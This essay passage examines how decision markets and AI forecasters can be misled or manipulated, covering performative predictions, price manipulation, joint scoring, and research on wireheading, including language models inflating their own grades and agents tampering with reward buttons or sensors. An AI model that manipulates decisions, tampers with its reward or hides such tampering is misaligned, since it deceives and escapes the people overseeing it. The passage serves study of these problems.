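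Open Philanthropy (2014) recorded other uses Hanson had in mind. An aid organisation could fund whichever project traders expect to prevent the most deaths, and investors could compare forecasts of a company's share price with and without its chief executive.

But generals tend to move troops when war already looks likely, so war could be more common after troop movements even if moving troops helped to prevent it.

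### A good policy with a bad price

Imagine a firm that is worth 100 in good times and 40 in bad times, which are equally likely. A new policy would add 10 in either case. The firm would be worth 80 on average with the policy and 70 without it, so it should adopt the policy.

Suppose that the managers adopt the policy only in bad times, which they can recognise before traders do. Traders who bet on the firm's value with the policy know that their bets will count only in bad times, so they pay 50. Traders who bet on its value without the policy pay 100. The policy therefore appears to reduce the firm's value by 50, even though it adds 10.

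Statisticians distinguish two quantities here. The *conditional* value, E[V | A], is the average value V in the cases where somebody adopts policy A. The *causal* value, E[V | do(A)], is what the average would be if somebody adopted it whatever the circumstances. If the managers adopt the policy with probability a in good times and 1 − a in bad times, the gap between the conditional prices is

E[V | A] − E[V | not A] = 10 + 60 (2a − 1)

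The 10 is what the policy does. The rest is what the decision reveals about the times.

| Chance of adoption in good times | Chance in bad times | Price with policy | Price without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| 25% | 75% | 65 | 85 | −20 |
| 40% | 60% | 74 | 76 | −2 |
| 50% | 50% | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| 75% | 25% | 95 | 55 | +40 |

The gap equals the policy's true effect only if adoption is equally likely in good and bad times. Even a mild tendency to adopt the policy in bad times makes it look harmful.

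If an AI replaced the managers and followed these prices, it would never adopt the policy. The exchange would refund every bet on what the firm would be worth under the policy, so nobody would lose money by pricing it at 50 or make money by correcting that price. In an ordinary prediction market, traders who made such a mistake would lose money when the contracts settled.

Prices can mislead even when decision-makers are well informed and choose correctly. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example about dismissing a chief executive. A simpler version has two equally likely situations. The firm is worth 70 in both if the executive goes, but if they stay it is worth 100 in the first and 30 in the second. A board that knows the situation keeps the executive in the first and dismisses them in the second, so traders value the firm at 100 if the executive stays and 70 if they go. An AI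 that knew only those prices would always keep the executive, for an average firm value of 65, whereas always dismissing them would give 70.

Hanson designed his example as a worst case. He tried many other relationships between the two values and concluded that the problem is rare. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* has a similar example about an election. The risk of a nuclear attack is two in seven whichever candidate someone puts in office, but it differs when calculated separately for the cases where each candidate wins.

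### The trick coin

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight compares conditional prices to medical statistics. People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D might reduce the risk of death only a little.

Dynomight argues that this problem remains even when the decision depends only on prices, with no manager who has private knowledge, and illustrates it with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Contracts on each coin pay $1 for heads. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds the bets on the other.

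Coin A is slightly better, but a contract on coin B can be worth more. Other traders may find out which way coin B lands. If it always lands heads, they will bid up its price, the organiser will flip it, and the contract will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund.

A commenter called So8res replied that this works only for people whose bets don't change the decision. Suppose you think a coin has a 40% chance of heads, and the organiser will flip it if the price ends above 50 cents. You might pay 45 cents because you think only people who know something good about the coin would push the price past 50. But if you accidentally push it to 51 yourself just before trading ends, the high price is no evidence that anyone knows something good about the coin, and you would want to sell. On this view, the prices of options that are unlikely to be chosen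 can be far too high, but nobody should push an option into first place without believing it is the best.

Manifold users ran the two-coin example as a market. Traders priced coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted, until the organiser revealed the truth about coin B a day before trading ended. The final prices were right. An AI that acted on them would have chosen well, but it might not have if it had used earlier prices.

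Dynomight then proposed a version in which traders don't know when the market will close. Every day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the organiser reveals the truth about coin B. Whichever happens first is therefore a toss-up. Let p be the chance that coin B always lands heads. If it has the higher price when the market closes, its contract breaks even at

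p / [½ + ½p] = 2p / (1 + p)

The numerator is the chance that the contract pays out, and the denominator is the chance that the buyer doesn't get a refund. With p at 59%, the price is about 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for coin A.

So8res's objection doesn't hold for this market, because traders can expect to profit by overpaying for coin B. A trader who pays 61 cents for it, putting it in first place, loses 2 cents on average if the market closes before the truth comes out. If the truth comes out first, the trader has a 59% chance of gaining 39 cents and otherwise gets a refund. Averaged over both cases, the bet earns more than 10 cents. Coin B would still have the higher price if its chance of heads were only 45%, so an AI that followed the prices could choose a coin much worse than coin A.

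### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices go wrong in both coin markets. He blames this on new information arriving after traders set prices but before somebody decides, and he advises avoiding this gap. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can open a new market just before each possible decision time, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the options. People who expect news about coin B can then bet on waiting.

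When a human decision-maker uses market prices for advice, Hanson recommends announcing the decision just before it happens and letting people with inside information trade. An AI can meet these conditions fairly easily if it has no information beyond the prices and always follows them. If it has also read the firm's private records, its choice reveals something about them, so to meet the conditions it would have to publish what it knows or trade on it. An AI that trades could also manipulate the price.

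Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts can't solve the problem completely. Suppose two people agree that a project has an 80% chance of success in the cases where its price is high enough for it to go ahead. One thinks it would succeed 70% of the time in the cases where the price is too low, and the other thinks 10%. Their overall estimates are very different, but the exchange refunds their bets in the cases where they disagree, so both will bid the same amount under any payout formula.

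A conditional price can therefore differ from a trader's estimate of what the project would do, but an AI may still choose the right project. Another commenter pointed out that an AI only needs the best option to have the highest price, and that beliefs about the low-price cases can affect the market on the alternative.

### Superstitions about what approval means

Other critics argue that a link between decisions and circumstances can arise even if prices determine every decision and nobody has inside information about the choice. They imagine a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in New York as a monument to prosperity, at a cost greater than its worth. If traders believe that such a proposal passes only when the economy is strong, they will expect welfare to be high whenever it passes and pay more for that option.

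In the firm example, suppose a statue would cost the firm 10, and traders expect the statue to win approval 75% of the time in good times and 25% in bad times. The price with the statue is then 75, and the price without it is 55. An AI following the prices would build the statue.

The belief can sustain itself. Someone who privately knows times are good wants to bet on the option that will go ahead, because bets on any other option are refunded and earn nothing. If everyone expects statues in good times, that person will bet on the statue option and help make the expectation true. Economists call this a *sunspot equilibrium*, after the idea that sunspots could move the economy if enough people believed they did.

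This could happen, but only if traders know a lot about the economy that is not already public. When everyone has good information about the economy, approval of a statue reveals little about it. People with private information could also bet on the economy directly, if there is a market for it that never refunds bets.

Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal markets at Ford, where traders bet on whether customers would like new car features. The contracts would pay out only for features that Ford tested. Contracts trading at low and middling prices were still priced much too high. Traders may have assumed that Ford would test a silly-sounding feature only if it had hidden merit. But Ford also changed the rules partway through, so the evidence is weak.

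### When action silences the warning

An AI could watch one forecast and act whenever it looked bad, instead of comparing options. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), by Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford, explains why this can make the forecast uninformative. If a central bank adjusted interest rates until private forecasters always expected inflation to be on target, the forecasts would never change, so the bank could no longer learn from them whether its interest rates were right.

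Suppose that a town has a flood risk of r percentage points if nobody does anything. An AI watches a market on floods and responds to a price of p cents with measures that cut the risk by kp points. Traders know this, so the correct price satisfies

p = r − kp, which gives p = r / (1 + k)

With k = 8, a 90% risk produces a price of 10 cents, and a 45% risk a price of 5 cents. The AI could recover the original risk by multiplying the price by nine, but if prices move in whole cents, its estimate moves in steps of nine percentage points. Traders also have less reason to investigate, because the better the AI is at preventing floods, the less they earn by correcting the price. Someone who discovers that the risk is 90% instead of 45% has found a pricing error of 5 cents, compared with 45 cents if the AI didn't respond to the forecast.

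In some cases, no forecast can be correct. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, any forecast above 70% leads to extra care, which lowers the true risk to 20%, while any forecast of 70% or less means no extra care and a true risk of 90%.

An AI rewarded for accuracy would predict exactly 70%, because that forecast has the lowest average squared error, 0.13. It is just too low to trigger extra care, so nine patients in ten die. A forecast slightly above 70% would save most of them, but its error would be about 0.41.

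### Forecasts that cause what they predict

Researchers call a forecast that influences its own outcome a *performative prediction*. Some of these forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a bank fails trades at 30 cents, most depositors stay, and the bank has a 30% chance of failing. If the price instead rises to 99 cents, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure rises to 99%. Either price is accurate once traders settle on it, so accuracy alone can't show which is better for the depositors.

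An AI rewarded for accurate forecasts would have an incentive to cause the bank run, because its average squared error is 0.21 if it predicts 30% and about 0.01 if it predicts 99%. Standard scoring rules give honest forecasts the best expected score when a forecast can't affect the outcome, but they also give better scores for events that are easier to predict. Hudson notes that in the worst case this could be an existential risk, since dead people are more predictable than living ones.

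Developers might create such a forecaster without meaning to. An AI could learn from historical data to search for whichever forecast scores best, then keep doing so once its forecasts affect events. Competition between companies could also favour forecasters whose predictions come true, whatever the reason.

Anyone who holds contracts on an event has a similar incentive to bring it about. If each contract pays $1 when the event happens and a trader owns N of them, raising the event's probability by Δ increases the trader's expected payout by NΔ dollars. Someone with 10,000 contracts on a bus lane causing delays would gain an average of $3,000 by making those delays 30 percentage points more likely. If they could do that by parking a few vans in the lane for $1,000, they would make an average profit of $2,000. An exchange can limit how many contracts each person holds, but an AI with many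 accounts might get around the limit.

### Selling a firm into a bad decision

Basing decisions on prices also makes possible a kind of manipulation that wouldn't otherwise work. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Itay Goldstein and Alexander Guembel, 2008) considers a firm whose managers use its share price to judge whether an investment is worthwhile. A speculator with no information borrows shares and sells them. The price falls, the managers conclude that traders know something bad, and they cancel a good investment. The firm is now worth less, so the speculator can buy the shares back cheaply.

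Suppose the firm is worth 120 with the investment and 100 without it. A speculator sells borrowed shares at an average price of 115. If the managers ignore the price, it returns to 120 and the speculator loses 5 a share. If they cancel the investment, the speculator buys the shares back at 100 and gains 15 a share.

The same manipulation doesn't work by buying shares, because someone who buys them to push the firm into a bad investment ends up owning part of a firm that has wasted money. An AI manager with a known rule, such as cancelling any investment when the price falls below 110, would be easier for a speculator to manipulate than a human manager who might ask why the price had dropped.

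Refunds make a similar trick cheap in a decision market. A landowner who wants a bus lane can bet that the city will do badly without one. If this lowers the price of the no-lane option enough for the AI to build the lane, the exchange refunds the bets, so the landowner loses no money even if the forecast was false. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways people who submit proposals could raise the relative price of approval without adding matching value.

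### Choosing at random

If an AI chose between options at random, traders could learn nothing about the times from its choices, so they would price the firm at 80 with the policy and 70 without it. But an AI that always chose at random would not use the prices, so researchers have looked for ways to randomise only some decisions.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that futarchy would otherwise accept. This does less damage than randomly adopting changes that traders expect to be harmful. He thinks it should give good forecasts of what happens without a change, although forecasts of what happens with one could still be biased.

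Making a few decisions at random doesn't help much if ordinary decisions count too. If the firm that adopts its policy only in bad times made 5% of its decisions by coin flip, the gap between the prices would shrink only from −50 to −47.

The exchange could instead refund all bets except those on the random decisions. Prices would then show causal values, as long as everyone bet honestly. But if the AI flipped a coin between two contractors in 1% of cases and otherwise hired the one with the higher market price, bets on each contractor would count in only one of every 200 cases. A contractor who would earn $1 million from the job could risk losing almost $200 million on dishonest bets and still expect to profit. Honest traders would have little reason to bet against them, because their money would be tied up in bets that almost never counted. One proposed remedy is to let traders bet with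 cheap claims that pay only if the random decision happens, instead of with cash.

Yiling Chen and colleagues gave a more complete solution in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). The decision-maker gives every option some chance and settles only the bets on the option taken. The exchange divides each payment by the chance that the option had. If an option has probability π and a forecast about it would normally earn s, the forecaster expects

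π × (s / π) = s

The probability cancels out, so forecasters have nothing to gain from changing it. The contractor's false bets would also cost their full amount on average, because a loss that counts once in 200 times would be 200 times as large. But traders would need enough money to cover such losses, which could keep many honest people out.

Hudson also points out that people may be unable to commit to choosing a terrible option at random, and may not know exactly how likely they are to choose each option. Hudson adds that training an AI this way takes enormous amounts of data if some options are very rare. A computer can follow exact probabilities more reliably, but nobody should want it to poison a reservoir one time in a million to improve forecasts.

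### Making two forecasters compete

Designers could instead ask AI forecasters what each option would lead to, but a single forecaster may benefit from misleading the decision-maker. In an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, one option has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the other has 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so it scores better when it gave that outcome a higher probability. Because outcomes of the 25% option are easier to predict, the forecaster can score better by understating the 50% option's chance so that the decision-maker takes the worse option. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

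Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that paying the forecaster in proportion to how well things turn out would solve this problem. But this requires a number for how good each outcome is, and designers turned to brain signals and prices because they didn't have one.

Hudson proposes asking two forecasters about the same options and giving each one its own score minus its rival's:

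S₁ = log p₁(o) − log p₂(o)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two forecasters gave to outcome o under the option taken. The decision-maker judges each option by the more favourable of the two forecasts. The table shows a forecaster's average score alone and with an honest rival.

| What the forecaster reports | Alone | With an honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| The truth: 50% and 25% | −0.69 (better option chosen) | 0 (better option chosen) |
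| 20% for the better option | −0.56 (worse option chosen) | −0.22 (better option chosen) |
| 60% for the worse option | −0.81 (worse option chosen) | −0.25 (worse option chosen) |

A lone forecaster gains by making the better option look worse than it is. When it competes with a rival, the same lie doesn't change the decision and lowers its score. Steering the decision toward an easily predicted option no longer helps either, because that raises both forecasters' scores equally.

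Hudson's main theorem is that when two or more forecasters compete like this, honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best option. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring that treats outcomes alike can achieve this. Forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest about the option taken, but some errors about the others may go unpenalised. If the decision-maker is willing to randomise among several good options, the incentive extends to all of those. Unlike Chen's method, this never requires giving terrible options a chance of being chosen.

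The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that two forecasters both know the better option has a 50% chance, but one of them wrongly gives the worse option 5% instead of 25%. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, both score zero. If it claims that the worse option has a 51% chance, the decision-maker takes that option. The claim is badly wrong, but the rival's forecast scores even worse, so the better-informed forecaster gains about 0.08 on average. An AI that knows much more than its rival could therefore still raise its score by steering decisions.

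Forecasters must also care only about their scores. Two copies of the same AI that told the same lie would each score zero, just as they would by telling the truth. Either could raise its score by exposing the other's lie, but might not if both wanted the worse option chosen for some other reason.

Leaving details out of the options can bring the original problem back. If someone asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can influence what they order by predicting that they won't enjoy their meal. Describing the options in more detail leaves less room for this but creates more options to compare. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can repeatedly split the options in half and discard one half, so 1,024 options need only ten comparisons.

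### The toy experiment

Hudson tested joint scoring using small neural networks as forecasters in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Another network, with random settings, determined how likely each outcome was after each action. The simulated decision-maker had random preferences and usually picked actions that looked good according to the forecasts. During training, the forecasters could learn how their predictions changed the decision, and so could learn to manipulate it.

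A forecaster trained only for accuracy became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because it steered the decision-maker towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all available actions improved at first and then got much worse, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting from further training. When forecasters competed against either an identical copy or a slightly different version of themselves, their accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

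Hudson also tried to retrain a forecaster that had already become manipulative. Competition between slightly different versions reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the incentive for it. Competition against an identical copy did no better than removing the incentive.

This is encouraging, but the networks were tiny and could affect the world only through their forecasts. The decision-maker's preferences were also fixed from the start. Two competing AIs might report honestly how a bus lane would affect a share price or a brain signal, but people would still have to decide whether they wanted that price or signal to go up.

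## Would an AI take control of the measurement itself?

An AI could also change the number it receives without influencing people, traders or decisions. A video app's AI might overwrite the output of its brain decoder, and a trading AI might send false prices to the program that computes its reward. This is called wireheading, after the rats that pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains.

Wireheading is different from a badly chosen measure. Suppose a city wants cooler streets and rewards an AI according to a thermometer at the airport. If the AI plants trees around the airport and nowhere else, the thermometer reads correctly, but the city is measuring the wrong thing. If the AI changes the thermometer's software so that it always reports 20 degrees, the reading no longer depends on the temperature. Putting a thermometer in every street would solve the problem with the trees but might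 not solve the one with the software, since an AI that can alter one thermometer may be able to alter them all.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward r that reaches the AI as

r = d(u(s))

Here s is the state of the world, u(s) is how good that state really is, and d is whatever happens to that value on its way to the AI. If nobody interferes, d changes nothing and r equals u(s). An AI that sets its sensor to always report the maximum has replaced d with a function that returns the maximum for every u(s). A badly chosen measure is therefore a mistake in u, and wireheading is a change in d.

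### Which cases count as wireheading

| What the AI does | What happens to the measurement | Wireheading? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a picture that the person likes | The headset records a real response | No |
| Stimulates the person's brain through an electrode | The headset correctly records the altered activity | Disputed |
| Overwrites the decoder's output | The reward no longer depends on the brain | Yes |
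| Buys Bitcoin just before a bet on its price settles | The exchange reports a price that someone really paid | No |
| Sends a false feed of orders to the software that computes the price | The reward depends on orders that nobody placed | Yes |
| Alters the record that settles a bet | The contract pays out for something that did not happen | Yes |

Some cases fall in between. If someone holds a hairdryer next to the airport thermometer, the thermometer correctly measures the hot air around it, but its reading doesn't reflect the weather. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) handle such cases by distinguishing two types of tampering. An AI can tamper with the program that turns information into a reward (the reward function) or, as in the hairdryer example, with the information that goes into it.

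They also include *feedback tampering*, in which an AI interferes with the data that people use to train or correct its reward function. An AI could do this to a brain decoder by influencing the recordings that developers use to retrain it.

Researchers don't all agree on what counts as tampering with the measurement. In one experiment, a robot learned to put its gripper between a camera and an object, so that it seemed to be holding the object. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) list this as *reward hacking*, a broader term for exploiting a flawed reward, and they consider wireheading a special case of it. But the robot also made the camera's view misleading, so this could equally count as tampering with the input.

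### When the instrument is a person

With brain signals, it is hardest to distinguish tampering with the measurement from helping the person the AI is supposed to serve, because that person's brain is part of the measuring equipment.

According to Everitt and colleagues, designers expect the reward to match their intentions only under certain conditions, for instance that nobody rewrites the reward program. An AI tampers if it makes one of those conditions fail. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. If the algorithms do this, and their task is to offer useful content, Everitt and colleagues would call it tampering. By the same reasoning, an AI that raises viewers' brain activity by making them anxious is tampering, or wireheading, even if the headset and decoder work perfectly.

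Africa and Ting's formal definition can give the opposite answer. Under it, an action counts as honest work if it affects the AI's observations only by changing the state of the world. A viewer's mood is part of the world, so making the viewer anxious would count as work, and so would switching on an electrode. If the designers describe the viewer's brain as part of the sensor, both actions count as wireheading. Everitt and Hutter's formula doesn't settle whether these actions are wireheading either, because it assumes that u stays fixed, and an electrode could change the person whose judgement u is supposed to represent.

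The comparison with rats can also mislead. The rats' reward came from their own brains, so the current bypassed the food and other things that normally produced it. An AI that stimulates a person's brain changes someone else's brain and still receives its own reward in the normal way.

What would stop the AI matters more to a designer than the label. Locking the decoder's software stops the AI from overwriting the output, but not from making viewers anxious.

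### The argument that a capable AI would tamper

Everitt and Hutter give the example of an AI that gets a reward of 1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent AI will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can modify its sensors to report the maximum reward whatever happens on the board.

Suppose an AI playing a board game receives a reward of 1 for a reported win and −1 for a reported loss. If it expects to win 60% of its games and lose the rest, its average reward without tampering is 0.2. If it thinks tampering with the report would work 95% of the time and lose it the game otherwise, tampering earns 0.9 on average. An AI that maximises expected reward will therefore tamper, but one that aims for a winning position on the board will not, because a false report doesn't win the game.

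Africa and Ting prove a version for an AI that acts over many steps. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is below 1. Honest work earns at most w on average, which is less than 1 because nobody does a job perfectly. Tampering always earns 1. Compare an AI that tampers from the start with one that works for a single step and then tampers:

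tamper from the start: 1 + γ/(1 − γ)

work once, then tamper: w + γ/(1 − γ)

Whatever the value of γ, the AI loses at least 1 − w if it works during that step instead of tampering. Even if it does the job almost perfectly, with w at 0.95, it gains at least 0.05 by tampering.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The AI must be able to tamper in every situation, tampering must always produce the maximum reward, and nobody may stop or punish it. Suppose instead that honest work earns 0.8 a step, γ is 0.99, and at each step there is a chance c that somebody notices the tampering and switches the AI off for good. Working honestly is then worth 0.8/0.01 = 80, and tampering at every step is worth

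1 / [1 − 0.99 (1 − c)]

If c, the chance of getting caught at each step, is 1%, that is only about 50. Tampering is worthwhile for the AI only if c is below about one in 400. But an AI that can control the measurement may also be able to hide the tampering, which would lower c.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) illustrates the argument with an agent in a simulated grid. The agent planned six steps ahead as it looked for a tile that dispensed reward. Another tile let it modify itself so that everything it perceived would be maximally rewarding. It searched normally until the self-modification tile was within six steps, then headed straight for it. After that, every action earned the maximum reward, so the agent had no reason to do anything useful. However, it chose its actions by predicted reward because it was programmed to.

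### Do trained AIs want reward?

Most modern AI systems have no such instruction. Training makes a system more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a system trained this way need not come to value reward itself. A chess program might learn to value strong positions, or just to make good moves, without ever representing the reward used to train it. If it never interfered with its sensor during training, training never made interference more likely. Such a program might understand that it could alter the sensor and still not want to.

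This is a good objection to the claim that *every* capable AI trained on reward will try to seize that reward. Everitt and colleagues don't answer it, because they define their agents as optimising reward and explicitly set aside whether training might produce a system with aims of its own.

But an AI can start tampering without valuing reward. If it happens to interfere with a decoder during training and the reward goes up, training will make it more likely to do so again. Some systems also search for the highest score while in use, as the picture-finding systems did with brain responses. If changing the score directly were an option and gave the highest score, such a system would choose it, whatever goals it had learned.

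Training an AI on a reward with one exploitable flaw may also lead it to exploit others. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) cites Denison and others, who found that language models trained in environments with exploitable rewards could go on to tamper with their own reward. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a security test had shown interest in how their scorer worked.

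### Language models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting tested what happens when a language model can set its own reward. They used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They trained the models for 500 rounds under three arrangements:

- **Control**: the model did the task, and an outside measure of accuracy determined its reward.
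- **Honest**: the model also gave itself a grade between 0 and 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- **Selfgrade**: the model's grade was its reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries in the Selfgrade arrangement, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was only about 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 in the Control arrangement, where an outside measure set its reward.

In the Honest arrangement, where their grades earned them nothing, models still exaggerated the accuracy of their summaries by about 0.55. They exaggerated it by about 0.92 when the grades were the reward, so the reward explains about 0.37 of that. The 0.55 may overstate the exaggeration, because Africa and Ting measured accuracy by how closely a summary's wording overlapped with a reference summary, and even a good summary can score well below 1 on that scale.

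Models exaggerated less on the film reviews, by about 0.20 with Selfgrade. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the answers right. A model can therefore keep doing useful work while it tampers, so its performance might not arouse suspicion.

This is clear evidence that training will strengthen tampering when tampering is easy. It is weaker evidence on whether a model would look for a way to tamper, because the researchers asked for a grade and the model only had to write a high number. To tamper, a chatbot rewarded through a headset would have to find the decoder and gain access to it. Africa and Ting also note that larger models might either resist inflating their grades or inflate them more subtly.

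### Satisfied agents that never finished the job

Metoyer used agents in a small grid world to test whether a limit on the total reward makes tampering pointless by limiting what there is to gain. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earned a reward of nearly 1 for reaching the goal quickly.

It also had three needs, which worked a little like hunger: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The total drive D was the sum of the squares of the needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent earned a reward equal to the fall in D. Added up over a whole attempt, the steps in between cancel out:

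(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Since D can't go below zero, no strategy could earn more than 0.75 from the needs. Metoyer then gave some of the agents a button that reset all three needs to zero.

| Task | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 71 of 80 training runs | 2 of 80 |
| A second task with a key, a door and a ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

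The best strategy was to press the button once or twice and still finish the task. On Metoyer's sample of layouts, this earned a total reward of at least 1.46, with later rewards counting slightly less. The trained agents earned only about 0.7, so they weren't maximising their reward. They kept their needs low but chose their actions almost at random. Some pressed the button less often than they would have by acting at random. Metoyer concludes that the learning algorithm failed to learn the task, which is different from learning to prefer the button.

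One likely reason is that the needs normally rewarded the agents for useful steps, such as opening the door. Once the button had emptied the needs, those steps earned little. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in one set-up, agents with no needs solved the main task in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 in 20 for agents with needs and a button.

Charging the agents for each press helped in the same set-up:

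| Cost of each press | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer predicted that agents would keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1, but they did not. Metoyer reports that 9 of the 23 hypotheses set out before the experiments failed, and calculated the best strategy only afterwards. The experiments used one learning algorithm and two simple worlds, so the same button might do less damage to another kind of AI.

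The behaviour of these agents supports Turner's objection in one respect, because training on a reward did not make them good at collecting it. But access to the button still ruined their work. A brain signal with a fixed maximum could cause the same trouble if an AI had an easy way to reset it.

### People who altered the result of a bet

A prediction market needs a *resolution source*, such as a weather station or a map, to determine what its contracts pay. Reporters have described several cases in which people, not AIs, tampered, or were suspected of tampering, with these sources.

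In April 2026, the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris recorded two strange temperature spikes. At the time, Polymarket used the station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the temperature on 15 April had peaked at 18.8°C and was falling when it jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at around the same time. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the day's high would not be 18°C. Bets for the two days totalled about $1.4 million, and each day attracted more than double the usual amount.

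A bet on an unlikely result can pay very well. The Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's report *Polymarket* (2026) mentions a trader who made 180 times their stake on the second spike, which means they bought contracts at about half a cent each. A trader holding such contracts can earn far more from a few minutes of warm air than the equipment to produce it costs.

France's weather service inspected the station and complained to the airport police about tampering. Weather enthusiasts speculated that somebody had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that nobody had confirmed the cause. Polymarket switched to a station at another Paris airport. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ adds that Polymarket did not reverse the payouts, and that critics thought the switch made little difference because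 the bets still depended on a single data provider.

A person with access to the record that settles a bet can change it directly. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, publishes an online map of the front line in Ukraine, which Polymarket often uses to settle bets. On 15 November 2025, the map showed a Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad that had not happened. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that this coincided with the settlement of a bet on whether Russia would capture the city by the middle of the month. According to Responsible Statecraft, an ISW staff member had apparently made the edit, Polymarket paid the winners, and the false advance was gone by the next morning. ISW (2025) confirmed that the edit was "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised. Its statement doesn't mention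 betting, so the motive is still an inference from the timing.

Bettors have also put pressure on people whose reporting is used to settle bets. A report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, *Cum funcționează Polymarket, piața de predicții unde se pariază milioane pe război*, based on an investigation by The Guardian, describes Polymarket users who threatened an Israeli journalist to get him to change an article so that they would win a bet on whether Iran had struck Israel on a particular day. They tried to tamper with a resolution source by changing a person's mind, which is close to the disputed cases with brain signals.

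An AI that held such contracts, or earned reward from their price, would have the same incentive as these bettors. It would have difficulty using a hairdryer, but it could edit an online map if it had the password, and it could write to a journalist as easily as anyone. The false record lasted less than a day in both Paris and Myrnohrad, but that was long enough to affect the bets.

People noticed the Paris spikes because neighbouring stations had recorded nothing unusual. A meteorologist whose firm certifies weather insurance was also watching the airport's readings closely. If an AI altered the output of one person's headset, there would be no similar readings from other devices to compare it with. The person could say how they felt, but designers use brain signals because they distrust such reports.

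## Can the objective be written so that influencing the signal does not pay?

An AI that could raise a headset's readings or a share price might not do so if it got no credit for the increase. Designers can therefore try to change what the AI gets credit for, even if it can still influence the signal.

### Treating the signal as evidence

Suppose a headset rates how much a viewer likes each picture, and an AI chooses between two pictures. Flicker adds 3 to the reading by exciting the viewer's brain in a way unrelated to liking.

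| | How much the viewer likes it | Reading | Reading minus the effect of flicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flickering picture | 4 | 7 | 4 |

An AI rewarded for the reading shows the flickering picture. If the AI instead treats the reading as evidence of how much the viewer likes the picture, and can correct for flicker, it subtracts the 3 that flicker adds and shows the ordinary picture. It could still inflate the reading, but would gain nothing by doing so.

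To make this correction, the AI has to take its own actions into account. The AI researcher Daniel Dewey used the term *observation-utility maximisation* for valuing the whole record of what an AI has done and observed. A 7 after a flickering picture can then count for less than a 5 after an ordinary one. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed plan reliably does the task, there is a way to score records that avoids tampering with the reward's input. But the scoring in their argument rewards the AI only for following that plan, and they admit that a designer who knew the plan could usually program it directly.

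Designers can correct a price in the same way. In the earlier share example, the AI buys 10,000 shares to push up the price and makes a net gain of $5,000. If the designers subtract the AI's own price impact, buying earns no reward and still loses money, so the AI buys nothing. But if their estimate of the impact is 40% too low, the AI is still rewarded for the 40% they didn't subtract. It then buys 4,000 shares and makes a net gain of $800.

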